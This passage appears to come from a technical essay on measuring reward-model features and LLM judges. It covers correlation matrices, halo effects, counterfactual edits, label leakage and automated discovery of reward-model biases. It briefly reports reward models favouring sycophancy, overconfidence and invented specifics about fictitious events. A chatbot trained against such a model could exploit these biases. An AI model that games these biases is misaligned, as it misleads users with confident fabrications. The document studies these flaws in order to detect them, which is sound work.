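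In the first matrix, t is 0.8 for the features, 0.7 for the human ratings, and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9 for the three checks. The features and the ratings each have a method effect of 0.3, and the two effects have unrelated causes. The checks have no method effect. The correctness and politeness features therefore correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3², or 0.22. Validity coefficients are in bold and reliabilities are in brackets.

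| | C feature | P feature | B feature | C human | P human | B human | C check | P check | B check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C feature | (0.90) | | | | | | | | |
| P feature | 0.22 | (0.90) | | | | | | | |
| B feature | 0.15 | −0.10 | (0.90) | | | | | | |
| C human | **0.56** | 0.11 | 0.06 | (0.80) | | | | | |
| P human | 0.11 | **0.56** | −0.17 | 0.19 | (0.80) | | | | |
| B human | 0.06 | −0.17 | **0.56** | 0.14 | −0.06 | (0.80) | | | |
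| C check | **0.72** | 0.14 | 0.07 | **0.63** | 0.13 | 0.06 | (0.95) | | |
| P check | 0.11 | **0.56** | −0.17 | 0.10 | **0.49** | −0.15 | 0.13 | (0.95) | |
| B check | 0.07 | −0.22 | **0.72** | 0.06 | −0.19 | **0.63** | 0.08 | −0.19 | (0.95) |

This matrix passes because its lowest validity coefficient is 0.49 and no correlation between different attributes is above 0.22. Politeness and brevity are negatively related whichever method measures them.

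Now suppose that the developer trained the features on the same panel's ratings, and that a confident tone raises every rating the panel gives. Each rating follows its attribute and the impression of confidence equally, at 0.6. Each feature follows the impression at 0.8 and its attribute at only 0.4. The checks are unchanged.

| | C feature | P feature | B feature | C human | P human | B human | C check | P check | B check |
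|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C feature | (0.90) | | | | | | | | |
| P feature | 0.67 | (0.90) | | | | | | | |
| B feature | 0.66 | 0.59 | (0.90) | | | | | | |
| C human | **0.72** | 0.53 | 0.50 | (0.80) | | | | | |
| P human | 0.53 | **0.72** | 0.41 | 0.43 | (0.80) | | | | |
| B human | 0.50 | 0.41 | **0.72** | 0.40 | 0.25 | (0.80) | | | |
| C check | **0.36** | 0.07 | 0.04 | **0.54** | 0.11 | 0.05 | (0.95) | | |
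| P check | 0.06 | **0.28** | −0.08 | 0.08 | **0.42** | −0.13 | 0.13 | (0.95) | |
| B check | 0.04 | −0.11 | **0.36** | 0.05 | −0.16 | **0.54** | 0.08 | −0.19 | (0.95) |

The features fail validation against the automatic checks because they correlate more strongly with one another (0.59 to 0.67) than with the checks of their own attributes (0.28 to 0.36). The politeness and brevity features also have a strong positive correlation, although polite answers are longer according to the checks.

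Without the last three rows, though, the features would pass all four tests. They correlate with the human ratings at 0.72, higher than the 0.56 in the first matrix, because the same impression affects both the features and the ratings. A researcher who had only the features and the panel would conclude that the worse features were more valid.

### What counts as an independent method

Two methods are independent here if they make mistakes for different reasons. Two probes trained on the same labels are not independent, and neither are a reward model and the language-model judge that labelled its training data. A high correlation between ArmoRM's "truthfulness" head and GPT-4's ratings would mainly show that the head had learned to imitate GPT-4, which labelled its training data. If GPT-4 overrates confident answers, the head probably will too.

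Replacing GPT-4 with another language model helps only to the extent that the two models make different errors. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) tested five open-weight judges and found that they disagreed 2.17 times more across model families than within them, after correcting for how each judge used the scale. Several judges from one family therefore provide less independent evidence than the same number from different families. For a similar reason, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main criterion and language-model ratings as a secondary one. Human judgements can also share a bias. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in one benchmark using only the surface form of the answers.

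Measures with different names can also correlate because they share a processing step. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.928 between a score for reaching the standard answer and a score for giving the same answer in three runs. The paper attributes this to the step that both scores use to extract the final answer. Some of the correlation may be real, since a model that always reaches the standard answer also gives the same answer in every run.

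Asking one judge for several scores at once can also link the scores. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on criteria assessed one at a time with its verdicts on the same criteria assessed together. In a set of medical conversations, the open language model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of individual criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain the differences, because repeated evaluations agreed at least 98% of the time. The verdict on each criterion depended on which others were present, which could create correlations between criteria that have little to do with the answers.

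Automatic tests can check correctness but not politeness or helpfulness, so the best available option may be to have a separate group of raters score each attribute. This prevents one person's impression of an answer from affecting several scores, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the groups share.

### How far reward dimensions separate

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what reward models represent about six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each property, they trained a linear probe on each model's final activations. No model ranked high on all six. UltraRM-13B, for example, had 90.9% accuracy on coherence but only 54.5% on harmlessness, with two possible labels for each.

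This suggests that a reward model can represent one property well and another poorly, but it doesn't show that the classifiers measure different things. The harmlessness labels come from a different dataset, with different answers, so UltraRM's uneven results may partly reflect the data. The other five sets of labels come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.85, so a classifier that had learned helpfulness could also do well on correctness. Testing each classifier on the labels for every other property would show how much the classifiers overlap.

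Nine of the 16 models in the main results scored between 90.7% and 91.1% on complexity. These models may all represent complexity equally well, but their scores would also be similar if most of the classifiers gave nearly every answer the most common label.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of preference data and used each one to train a chatbot. For every property, a reward model's accuracy correlated at more than 0.8 with how often its chatbot won comparisons on that property. This is evidence that the probes predict results, but more data may have improved accuracy and win rates on all the properties together. Showing that the properties are separate would also require accuracy on correctness to predict wins on correctness better than it predicts wins on coherence, for example.

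A developer can also train the preference score and the attribute scores together. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with one linear output trained on comparisons between answers and others trained on ratings of individual attributes. With a 7-billion-parameter model, joint training raised the RewardBench score of the averaged attribute outputs from 66.0 to 79.9. RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers overall, so the attribute outputs became better at predicting preferences. They may have become better measures of their attributes, or they may have come to reflect overall preference more.

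The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions,

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

where c and ε are constants for a given model and dataset. The main assumption is that the attributes, taken together, correlate positively with preference. An answer with a high preference score then can't have a very low average attribute score. But the guarantee covers only the average. If c is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, an answer with a preference score of 2 must average at least 0.8, and it could do so with 1.6 for helpfulness, 1.6 for coherence and −0.8 for correctness.

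### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be believable. He concluded that a general impression of each man had influenced every rating, and called this the halo effect. Language models used as judges may have a similar problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* warns that they often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

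To measure halo, Sunkavalli (2026, *LLM Judges as Raters*) had 12 language-model judges score 977 Brazilian school essays on five competencies, three times each. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and analysis. The raw correlations between a judge's five scores are a poor measure of halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. Residual halo is the average correlation between the parts of the five scores that this model did not predict.

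The judges averaged 0.264 on this measure, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of American essays and 0.26 on another. The judges narrowly exceeded the human average on the test Sunkavalli had registered.

However, the judges and the humans had scored different essays, written in different languages. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the American essays and analysed their scores together with those of the human raters. On the first set, the judges' halo ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two humans. On the second, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge exceeded the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli says this check supersedes the registered comparison, but regards the question as unresolved.

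The same human ratings gave a residual halo near zero when the analysis included only the two humans and above 0.36 when it also included many judges. This is probably because the model estimates an essay's quality from the scores themselves. With only two humans, their general impressions become part of the estimated quality and drop out of the residuals. Adding many judges makes the estimate mostly reflect the judges' scores, so a human's different impression of an essay remains in the residuals. A residual halo of 0.26 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which other raters were in the analysis.

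When Sunkavalli asked six of the cheaper judges to score each competency in a separate request, the median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

### From halo in the ratings to correlated heads

These judges were language models, not reward models, but attribute heads learn from ratings by people and language models. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a public dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness ratings correlate at 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. Training on these ratings would do little to teach a reward model to separate helpfulness from correctness.

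The correlation of 0.94 looks too high for ratings with independent errors. In that case, the correlation between two measures can't exceed

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

*Poolwise* (2026) puts the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 annotator at 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness. Averaging five such annotators would raise both reliabilities to about 0.89, which would also be the upper limit on the correlation between the two ratings. The correlation between the published ratings, which combine several annotators, exceeds this limit, which suggests that the annotators' errors on the two attributes overlap. The overlap might be a halo effect, or it might have a simpler cause. An annotator who misses a wrong date will probably overrate both the correctness and the helpfulness of the answer.

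Either kind of shared error can pass into a reward model. Suppose each rating is the sum of an attribute, a general impression and some noise, all independent and each with a variance of 1. The impression then accounts for one third of each rating's variance, so ratings of two different attributes correlate at 0.33. A linear head fitted to a sum of quantities equals the sum of the heads fitted to each quantity separately. Every attribute head trained on the same answers will therefore contain the same extra term, which predicts the impression.

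The heads can correlate more strongly than the ratings did, because they learn the predictable part of a rating and leave out the noise. If they predict the attributes and the impression perfectly, their scores on a set of answers correlate at 0.50. If they can predict the whole impression from the activations but only half the variance of each attribute, the correlation rises to 0.67. These correlations need not match the cosines between the heads' directions. A developer who sees a correlation of 0.67 between "correctness" and "politeness" can't tell from the heads alone whether the two attributes are actually correlated.

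### When good answers are good in several ways

The qualities that reward features are meant to measure often occur together. A capable model may get its facts right, follow instructions and write clearly, and an easy prompt may make all three easier. A correlation between two reward features is therefore not a fault in itself. Researchers can use the matrix to check whether independent methods find a similar correlation. If automatic tests of correctness and a separate panel's ratings of politeness correlate at 0.5, two features that also correlate at 0.5 may both be accurate.

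Where independent measures are scarce, researchers can remove some of the obvious common causes of correlation between scores. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, did this for a language-model judge that scored answers for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. The raw scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Differences in prompt difficulty and in the strength of the models being judged move all four scores up or down together. With these effects removed, helpfulness still correlated at 0.75 with instruction following, 0.71 with honesty and 0.64 with truthfulness. The developers then used helpfulness as the only score in a later stage of training.

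Differences between prompts and models explain only a small part of the correlations. The rest may be a halo effect, or it may be real, because a false statement makes one answer both less truthful and less helpful than another from the same model. Adjusting for prompts and models can also remove real differences. According to *Poolwise*, 64% of the variance in HelpSteer2's complexity ratings is between prompts, compared with 7% for correctness. Some questions need more complex answers, so subtracting the average for each prompt would discard most of what people meant by complexity.

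### When two methods barely agree

Correlations between measures of the same trait can also be far too low. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) estimated 26 psychological traits, such as neuroticism and attitudes to risk, from 5,001 Reddit posts. One method looked up words in emotional and social dictionaries, and the other had GPT-4o identify psychological patterns in the text. GPT-4o then used each method's results to fill in personality questionnaires as if it had written the post.

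The two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at 0.06 on average, and no trait exceeded 0.12. Correlations between different traits were similarly low. But within a single post, the two methods' sets of 26 scores correlated at 0.71 on average. Harry and colleagues conclude that both methods capture the same traits but are calibrated differently.

That explanation is hard to accept, because ordinary differences in calibration don't lower a correlation. If one method scored every post two points higher than the other, or used a scale twice as wide, the correlation for each trait would stay the same. The agreement within posts can arise without any information about who wrote them. If both methods give nearly everyone a high score for kindness and a low one for gambling, even different people's profiles will look alike. The formula for profile agreement uses the scores from before Harry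 and colleagues standardised each trait, so it includes these shared averages. Comparing one method's profile of each post with the other method's profile of a random post would show how much of the 0.71 the averages explain.

Two sets of reward features can produce similar profiles for each answer and still disagree about which answers are more polite. This can happen when every answer in a test set is quite polite and not very brief. Similar profiles are therefore not enough to justify a label such as "politeness", which requires agreement about which answers are more polite.

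### Coefficients borrowed from other data

A reliability coefficient chosen for the diagonal of the matrix because it is easy to calculate may not reflect a judge's errors. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates this with KR-20, a coefficient for tests made up of yes-or-no items. KR-20 is high when answers that satisfy one item also tend to satisfy the others. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge short science answers against ten-point checklists, and knew in advance which points each answer contained. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts, but KR-20 was 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 calculated from the error-free verdicts.

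A perfect judge would have scored no higher than 0.52, so the low value is not evidence of a poor judge. KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ from one another. In Zhu's simulations, changing only that spread moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed the same. To assess the judge itself, a researcher needs known correct verdicts or has to vary the judge or its instructions. For a reward feature, that could mean repeating the training run.

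Validity coefficients also depend on how much the answers vary. Coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.63 in the original HelpSteer ratings but at only 0.50 in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 attributes the drop to its use of stronger models, whose answers were mostly coherent, which left less variation to correlate. An unchanged coherence feature could therefore look less valid on the newer dataset. Features should be compared on the same answers, and a coefficient from one dataset may not hold on another.

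A constant difference between two sets of scores also doesn't affect their correlation. All 12 of Sunkavalli's judges had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. A constant shift doesn't change rankings, but it matters if a developer blocks every answer whose "safety" score is below a fixed threshold. Even if the feature correlates well with human judgements, the developer could block far too many answers or far too few.

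## Experiments that edit the text

The score C + 0.6N mixes correctness (C) with confident tone (N). It separates correct answers from wrong ones as perfectly as correctness alone does, but it also changes when the tone changes and correctness doesn't. Klein's proof of this point suggests testing a score by rewriting a text so that only the nuisance, in this case tone, changes and seeing whether the score changes too. Researchers call such a rewrite a counterfactual edit. It can separate two properties that always occur together in the available data, which no correlation can do.

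### Equally accurate probes can respond differently

Klein ran this experiment on probes of two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four combinations of target and nuisance.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edits that passed the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 41% |
| Short biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 93% |
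| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation, such as "not" | 58% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First-person words | 68% |

Crowd workers had written the restaurant edits for an earlier dataset. A language model wrote the rest, for instance by swapping a surgeon's pronouns and first name, or by changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Two language-model judges then compared each edited text with its original without knowing which was which. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found that the target was unchanged and the text was still fluent. Both also had to agree that the nuisance had changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where Klein checked this with a word list. Because any rewrite might change a score slightly, Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms and changed neither the target nor the nuisance.

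For the main test, Klein trained the probes on samples in which the nuisance matched the target in 90% of texts. Each setting had 70 ordinary probes, which differed in their fitting method and in the layer they read. Klein defined a probe's nuisance sensitivity as

average change in score when only the nuisance changes / average gap in score between the two target classes

A value of 0 means that changing the nuisance causes no net change in the score, and a value of 1 means that it moves the score as far as changing the target would.

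In the restaurant setting, nine of the Qwen probes were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one, which ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 97% of the time. Their nuisance sensitivities ranged from 0.54 to 0.83, meaning that rewriting only the reviewer's opinion of the food moved the "service" score 54% to 83% of the way from one verdict on the service to the other. For the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were equally accurate, and changing the person's gender moved their scores by 0.09 to 0.42 of the gap between surgeons and nurses. First-person words moved the scores of the most accurate probes by 0.11 to 0.22, and negation moved them by at most 0.12. Placebo edits had little effect, with a median change of 0.01 to 0.06.

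More accurate probes did not reliably have lower nuisance sensitivity. Among probes with competitive accuracy, the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting and the language model. Editing the target didn't identify the better probes either. Changing the opinion of the service moved the scores of all the most accurate restaurant probes by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between classes. All of these probes would therefore meet Borsboom and colleagues' requirement for a valid measure, that variations in the attribute cause variations in the score.

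### How the nuisance gets into a probe

The two Amazon settings show that a correlation found only in the training sample is enough to make a probe sensitive to a nuisance. Among ordinary reviews, negation appears in 64% of negative ones and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. Yet when Klein selected training samples with the same 90% match for each nuisance, the median probe's sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Similarly, if a researcher trains a correctness probe on a few thousand answers and the correct ones happen to sound confident, the probe may reward confidence in other answers too.

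When target and nuisance were unrelated in the training samples, average sensitivity fell to within 0.08 of zero for the most accurate probes in three of the settings. In the restaurant setting, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen. However, positive and negative changes can cancel in an average. In absolute terms, edits to the food opinion still moved the median restaurant probe by 0.25 of the gap between classes. Klein suggests that part of the remaining effect is geometric, because the models' internal directions for service and food are closely aligned, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83.

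A developer who relied on the usual accuracy figures would choose the worse training data. The best restaurant probe for Qwen scored 0.966 when its training and test texts both had the 90% match between food and service opinions. It scored 0.924 when neither did, because the opinion of the food no longer helped predict the opinion of the service.

Researchers can't always collect balanced data, so Klein also tried choosing the probe that was most accurate on conflicting texts, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food, rather than the most accurate probe overall. This requires labels for the nuisance but no edits. Klein also removed from the activations the directions that separated texts by nuisance within each target class, then fitted "nuisance-erased" probes. The table gives the nuisance sensitivity of the chosen probe for Qwen.

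| Target and nuisance | Most accurate overall | Most accurate on conflicting texts | Same rule, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Opinion and negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Opinion and first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

These choices lowered accuracy by at most 0.012 on average. They are worth making, but the best restaurant probe's score still moved a third of the way between classes when only the food changed. Accuracy on conflicting texts is also a poor measure of validity by itself, because a score that reversed the nuisance would be perfectly accurate on texts where target and nuisance always disagree.

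Klein tested linear probes, not a reward model. ArmoRM's attribute heads are also linear, so they could come to respond to a nuisance variable such as tone in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show how much they do.

### Why one rewrite gives a biased answer

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much an attribute, such as length or positive sentiment, changes a reward model's final score when everything else about the answer stays the same. The simplest estimate is the average reward of answers with the attribute minus the average reward of answers without it, but this includes the effect of any other differences between the two groups. A language model can instead rewrite each answer to add or remove the attribute, but language models also tidy up the text as they rewrite, even when told to change nothing else.

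To show the effect of tidying, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, which was whether a film review begins with a vowel. They put typos into 30% of the words in the reviews that did, and left the other reviews alone. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to change how it began, and rewrote the result to change it back. A reward model gave two of the reviews these scores:

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
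|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Begins with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the review with typos and 0 for the other. The average of −1.0 reflects typos rather than opening vowels, because GPT-4o corrected the typos when it rewrote the review, and the reward model gives lower scores to text with typos. Comparing the two rewrites with each other avoids this problem, since both have been through GPT-4o and neither has typos. The effects are then −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, an average of −0.05.

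The general argument is short. Suppose the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the attribute and a part e that depends on whatever the rewriter changes by accident. If the attribute is worth a points, an original that has it differs from its first rewrite by

a + e(original) − e(rewritten)

while the second rewrite differs from the first by

a + e(rewritten) − e(rewritten) = a

on average. The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The accidental changes must follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriter is changing the attribute, and they must be worth the same number of points whether or not the answer has the attribute.

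The assumption about direction could easily fail for tone. GPT-4o might add 20 words of caveats whenever it makes an answer more hesitant and delete 20 words whenever it makes one more confident. The two rewrites would then differ in length as well as tone, and rewriting again wouldn't remove the difference. If the reward model adds 0.01 points for each word, the method would understate the reward for confidence by 0.2 points. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as sufficient for the method to work and don't claim that they always hold.

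They also tested the method where the true effect should be close to zero. They scored film reviews with a classifier trained only to recognise positive opinions and estimated the effect of length on its output. As they selected samples in which a larger share of the long reviews were positive, the simple comparison of averages changed sharply and the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs about $60.

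### What double rewriting found in reward models

On several leading reward models, including ArmoRM, simple averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may come mainly from such averages, since longer answers in the test data tend to differ in other ways. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was designed to correct several biases in an earlier model, including one towards length. Double rewriting showed less improvement than simple averages did, and the new model may have begun to penalise complexity.

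*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that they still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Overconfidence is the most worrying of these for a feature labelled "correctness".

Researchers also have to choose which answers to average over. Reber and colleagues found that adding an attribute to answers that lack it can have a substantially different effect on the reward than removing it from answers that have it. A developer who fears that a chatbot will learn to sound confident should measure how the reward changes when hesitant answers are made confident, because that is the change training would reward.

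Reber and colleagues measured only the final reward, but the same arithmetic works for a learned feature if its score replaces the reward. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used single rewrites to train and check features inside five reward models. They trained a network like a sparse autoencoder on the difference in activations between preferred and rejected answers, and reserved one feature for each of seven attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. They trained each feature on measured differences between ordinary answers, such as word count, and most features also on rewrites that deliberately raised or lowered the attribute. They then removed each kind of training in turn.

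| Training | Correlation with the attribute | Rewrites that moved the feature the right way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary differences and rewrites | 0.52–0.58 | 99–100% |
| Without attribute rewrites | 0.49–0.58 | 72–80% |
| Without ordinary differences | 0.13–0.20 | 99–100% |

Leaving out the attribute rewrites hardly affected the correlations, but 20–28% of rewrites then moved a feature in the wrong direction, which a check of correlations alone would have missed. The features in the last row passed the rewriting test almost perfectly but barely tracked the same attributes in ordinary answers. They had probably learned to recognise changes specific to the rewriting procedure. Liu and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and reserved an extra feature for changes common to all the rewrites. For verbosity and emojis, they also subtracted the effect of a matched control rewrite, which serves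 the same purpose as Klein's placebo edits.

Developers usually want a reward model to ignore all seven attributes. Correctness is harder to test this way, because the rewriter has to know the right answer and no word count or list of phrases can measure correctness in ordinary answers.

### A valid score must also react

A feature that gave every answer the same score would pass every test for nuisance sensitivity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* therefore requires a valid judge to give the same verdict when an edit leaves the construct unchanged and a different verdict when an edit changes it. The experiments tested seven language models used as judges, not reward models.

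The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence allowed. Relevant edits made a claim broader, for instance by changing "some" to "all", or firmer, for instance by deleting "may". Irrelevant edits changed formatting, formality or clause order. Three annotators compared 478 original sentences with their edited versions, without knowing which was which, and decided whether one claimed more than the other. The researchers kept the 342 edits that most annotators said had the intended effect and that belonged to a type on which the annotators agreed well enough.

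On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the relevant edits that should have altered it. They do distinguish the two kinds of edit, since they changed their verdict almost six times as often after relevant edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, changing its verdict on 56% of relevant edits, and Llama 4 Scout was the least, at 9%. Some misses may occur because the grading scale is too coarse to reflect small changes that a judge detects.

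A single number that combines stability and sensitivity can hide complete failure. A judge that never changes its verdict has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and a judge that always changes it has the reverse. Both average 0.5, and neither has to read the text. Unequal weights don't solve the problem. With 90% of the weight on stability, the judge that never changes its verdict scores 0.90, above the seven real judges' average of 0.88.

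Two judges' sensitivities are not directly comparable either, because each depends on the cut-off the researchers chose for turning that judge's grades into verdicts. A different cut-off could make the same judge more sensitive and less stable. The researchers therefore compared the judges at cut-offs where each was stable on at least 90% of irrelevant edits.

A reward feature gives a continuous score, so the corresponding two numbers are how far the score moves when the target changes and how far it moves when a nuisance changes. In Klein's units, the score C + 0.6N moves by 1 when correctness changes and by 0.6 when tone changes. Reporting only the first number would make the feature look perfect.

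The judges noticed broader claims more often than firmer ones (38% compared with 26%), and they reacted to only 21% of the edits that deleted a hedge. These deletions were relevant in this task because they made a claim stronger than the evidence supported. For a feature labelled "correctness", they might be irrelevant if the statement is true either way. Researchers should use the definition of the construct to decide which edits are relevant before they look at how the feature responds.

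### Labels that surface form can predict

Judges agree well with public test sets even though they miss so many relevant changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* offers one explanation, that many of the labels in those sets can be guessed without understanding the answers. This is a form of label leakage, in which something other than the construct reveals the label. The researchers trained simple classifiers only on surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting and counts of hedging words. The classifiers had to pick which of two answers the test set counted as better, so random guessing would be right half the time.

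| Test set | Labels predicted from surface form |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

RewardBench's designers limited the length of the preferred answers to prevent a bias toward longer ones. The limit reversed the bias, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench did best because its designers wrote every answer at three levels of style and compared all the combinations, so style alone is little help in choosing the preferred answer.

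ArmoRM scores 89.0 overall on RewardBench, far above the classifiers' 62.4, so these percentages don't mean that reward models succeed mainly by using surface form. The classifiers had also trained on labels from the same test set, and the rules they learned worked poorly on another test set. The human votes in MT-Bench may accurately record what people liked, and people may simply have liked longer answers. But agreement with 62% of RewardBench's labels is no evidence that a judge or feature does more than a classifier that can't tell whether an answer is true.

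In some subjects, a single cue strongly predicts the label. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches a dataset for such cues without being told what to look for. In the safety questions of RewardBench 2, the strongest cue was apologetic refusal, which predicted the label correctly every time it appeared. A feature that detected only apologies could therefore look like a good measure of safety. The program also found that the factuality labels depended on the use of headings, and that a teacherly opening sentence helped predict which maths answer was labelled better.

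Pairs in which the cue favors the answer people rejected are more informative. Liu and colleagues selected 1,000 pairs from LMArena votes in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. Their five reward models agreed with people on only 33% of these pairs on average, ranging from 20% to 51%. The selection makes this figure look worse than it should, because it picks out votes that go against people's usual taste, some of which may be careless. Still, models that ignored length and formatting would probably have agreed with people more than half the time.

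### Edits that change more than intended

All of this evidence depends on the edits changing only what the researcher intended. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, one of the irrelevant edits was meant to pad sentences with filler, but the language model that wrote the padding used phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim that the evidence didn't support. For 67% of the padded sentences in the first batch, most annotators thought the claim had changed. Rewording the instructions three times didn't fix this. A program that rejected a fixed list of phrases reduced the figure to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed too often about whether adding detail changes a claim. The researchers excluded both kinds of edit that added length, so the judges' 94.5% stability doesn't measure whether longer sentences sway them.

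Klein's edits had similar faults despite the two judges. In one edit that added a negation, "one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary", which is weaker praise. Two other language models read a sample of the accepted negation edits and rated 12–22% of them as wrong. Klein left a fifth setting out of the main results because of such faults. Its target was whether a comment was toxic, and its nuisance was whether the comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. Replacing one group with another often changes the meaning of a comment. For example, a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple becomes a different accusation if the couple is straight. Only 13% of these swaps passed both judges.

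In the restaurant setting, where people had also labelled the edits, strict filtering raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94% but discarded half of the correct ones. The remaining edits may be unusually simple, and the choice of filter affects the size of the result. Across all the human-written edits, the most accurate Qwen probes had nuisance sensitivities of 0.61 to 1.15, compared with 0.46 to 0.89 for the accepted edits. The ranking of the probes changed much less, so Klein's comparisons between probes are more reliable than the exact figures.

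Some attributes can't be edited in some texts. Reber and colleagues had a neutral question about folding clothes rewritten to be positive and then negative again, and the final version was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". They recommend reading samples of the rewrites and using only datasets in which the attribute makes sense for every text.

Placebo edits can show whether a feature responds to rewriting in general, provided they change about as much text as the real edits. Klein's placebo edits changed less text than the crowd workers' rewrites, so they probably understate how much those rewrites would have moved the scores by accident. If three language models from different companies edit the same answers and the effect appears with all of them, it is less likely to come from one model's habits.

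A text's correctness is easy to edit when it depends on a single date or number. It is much harder to edit in a long proof, where fixing one wrong step may require changing every later line and may also make the proof longer and clearer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a method that trains reward models on language-model rewrites so that they respond to relevant attributes and ignore irrelevant ones, and acknowledges that perfect counterfactual texts are unattainable. Developers who train on such rewrites need a different kind of edit for validation, preferably written by people. Otherwise the reward model may pass validation by responding to the rewriter's habits, as some features in *BiasReducer* seem to have done.

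### Nuisances that nobody thought to name

Klein measured sensitivity to attributes that someone had named in advance, such as food or gender, so a feature could pass every such test and still depend on something nobody had considered. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to look for such attributes. It read answers along with their rewards from Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, and suggested attributes that the higher-scoring answers seemed to share. Another language model rewrote answers to have or lack each attribute. The researchers kept the attributes that the reward model favoured but a separate language-model judge disfavoured, asked for variations on the best ones, and repeated the process.

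Of 17 candidates that reached the final test on unseen prompts, 10 held up for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words when users asked for the assistant's opinion on political events. This preference would be hard to predict, and the search found it only because a typo in one sampled answer led to suggestions about typography.

When users asked about events that had never happened, the reward model scored answers with specific invented details an average of 2.5 points higher, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 93% under the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge preferred these answers only 16% of the time. Because accurate answers often contain specific names and figures, a feature that responded to such details would look like a correctness feature on most questions, but it would be badly wrong on questions about invented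 events.

The search can find only attributes that one language model can describe and another can edit, and it discards any that the judge also favours. If the judge and the reward model both favour confident answers, for example, confidence will never appear on the list. The search produced candidates for only 7 of the 20 topics, which may mean that the reward model has few biases on the others or that the search missed them.

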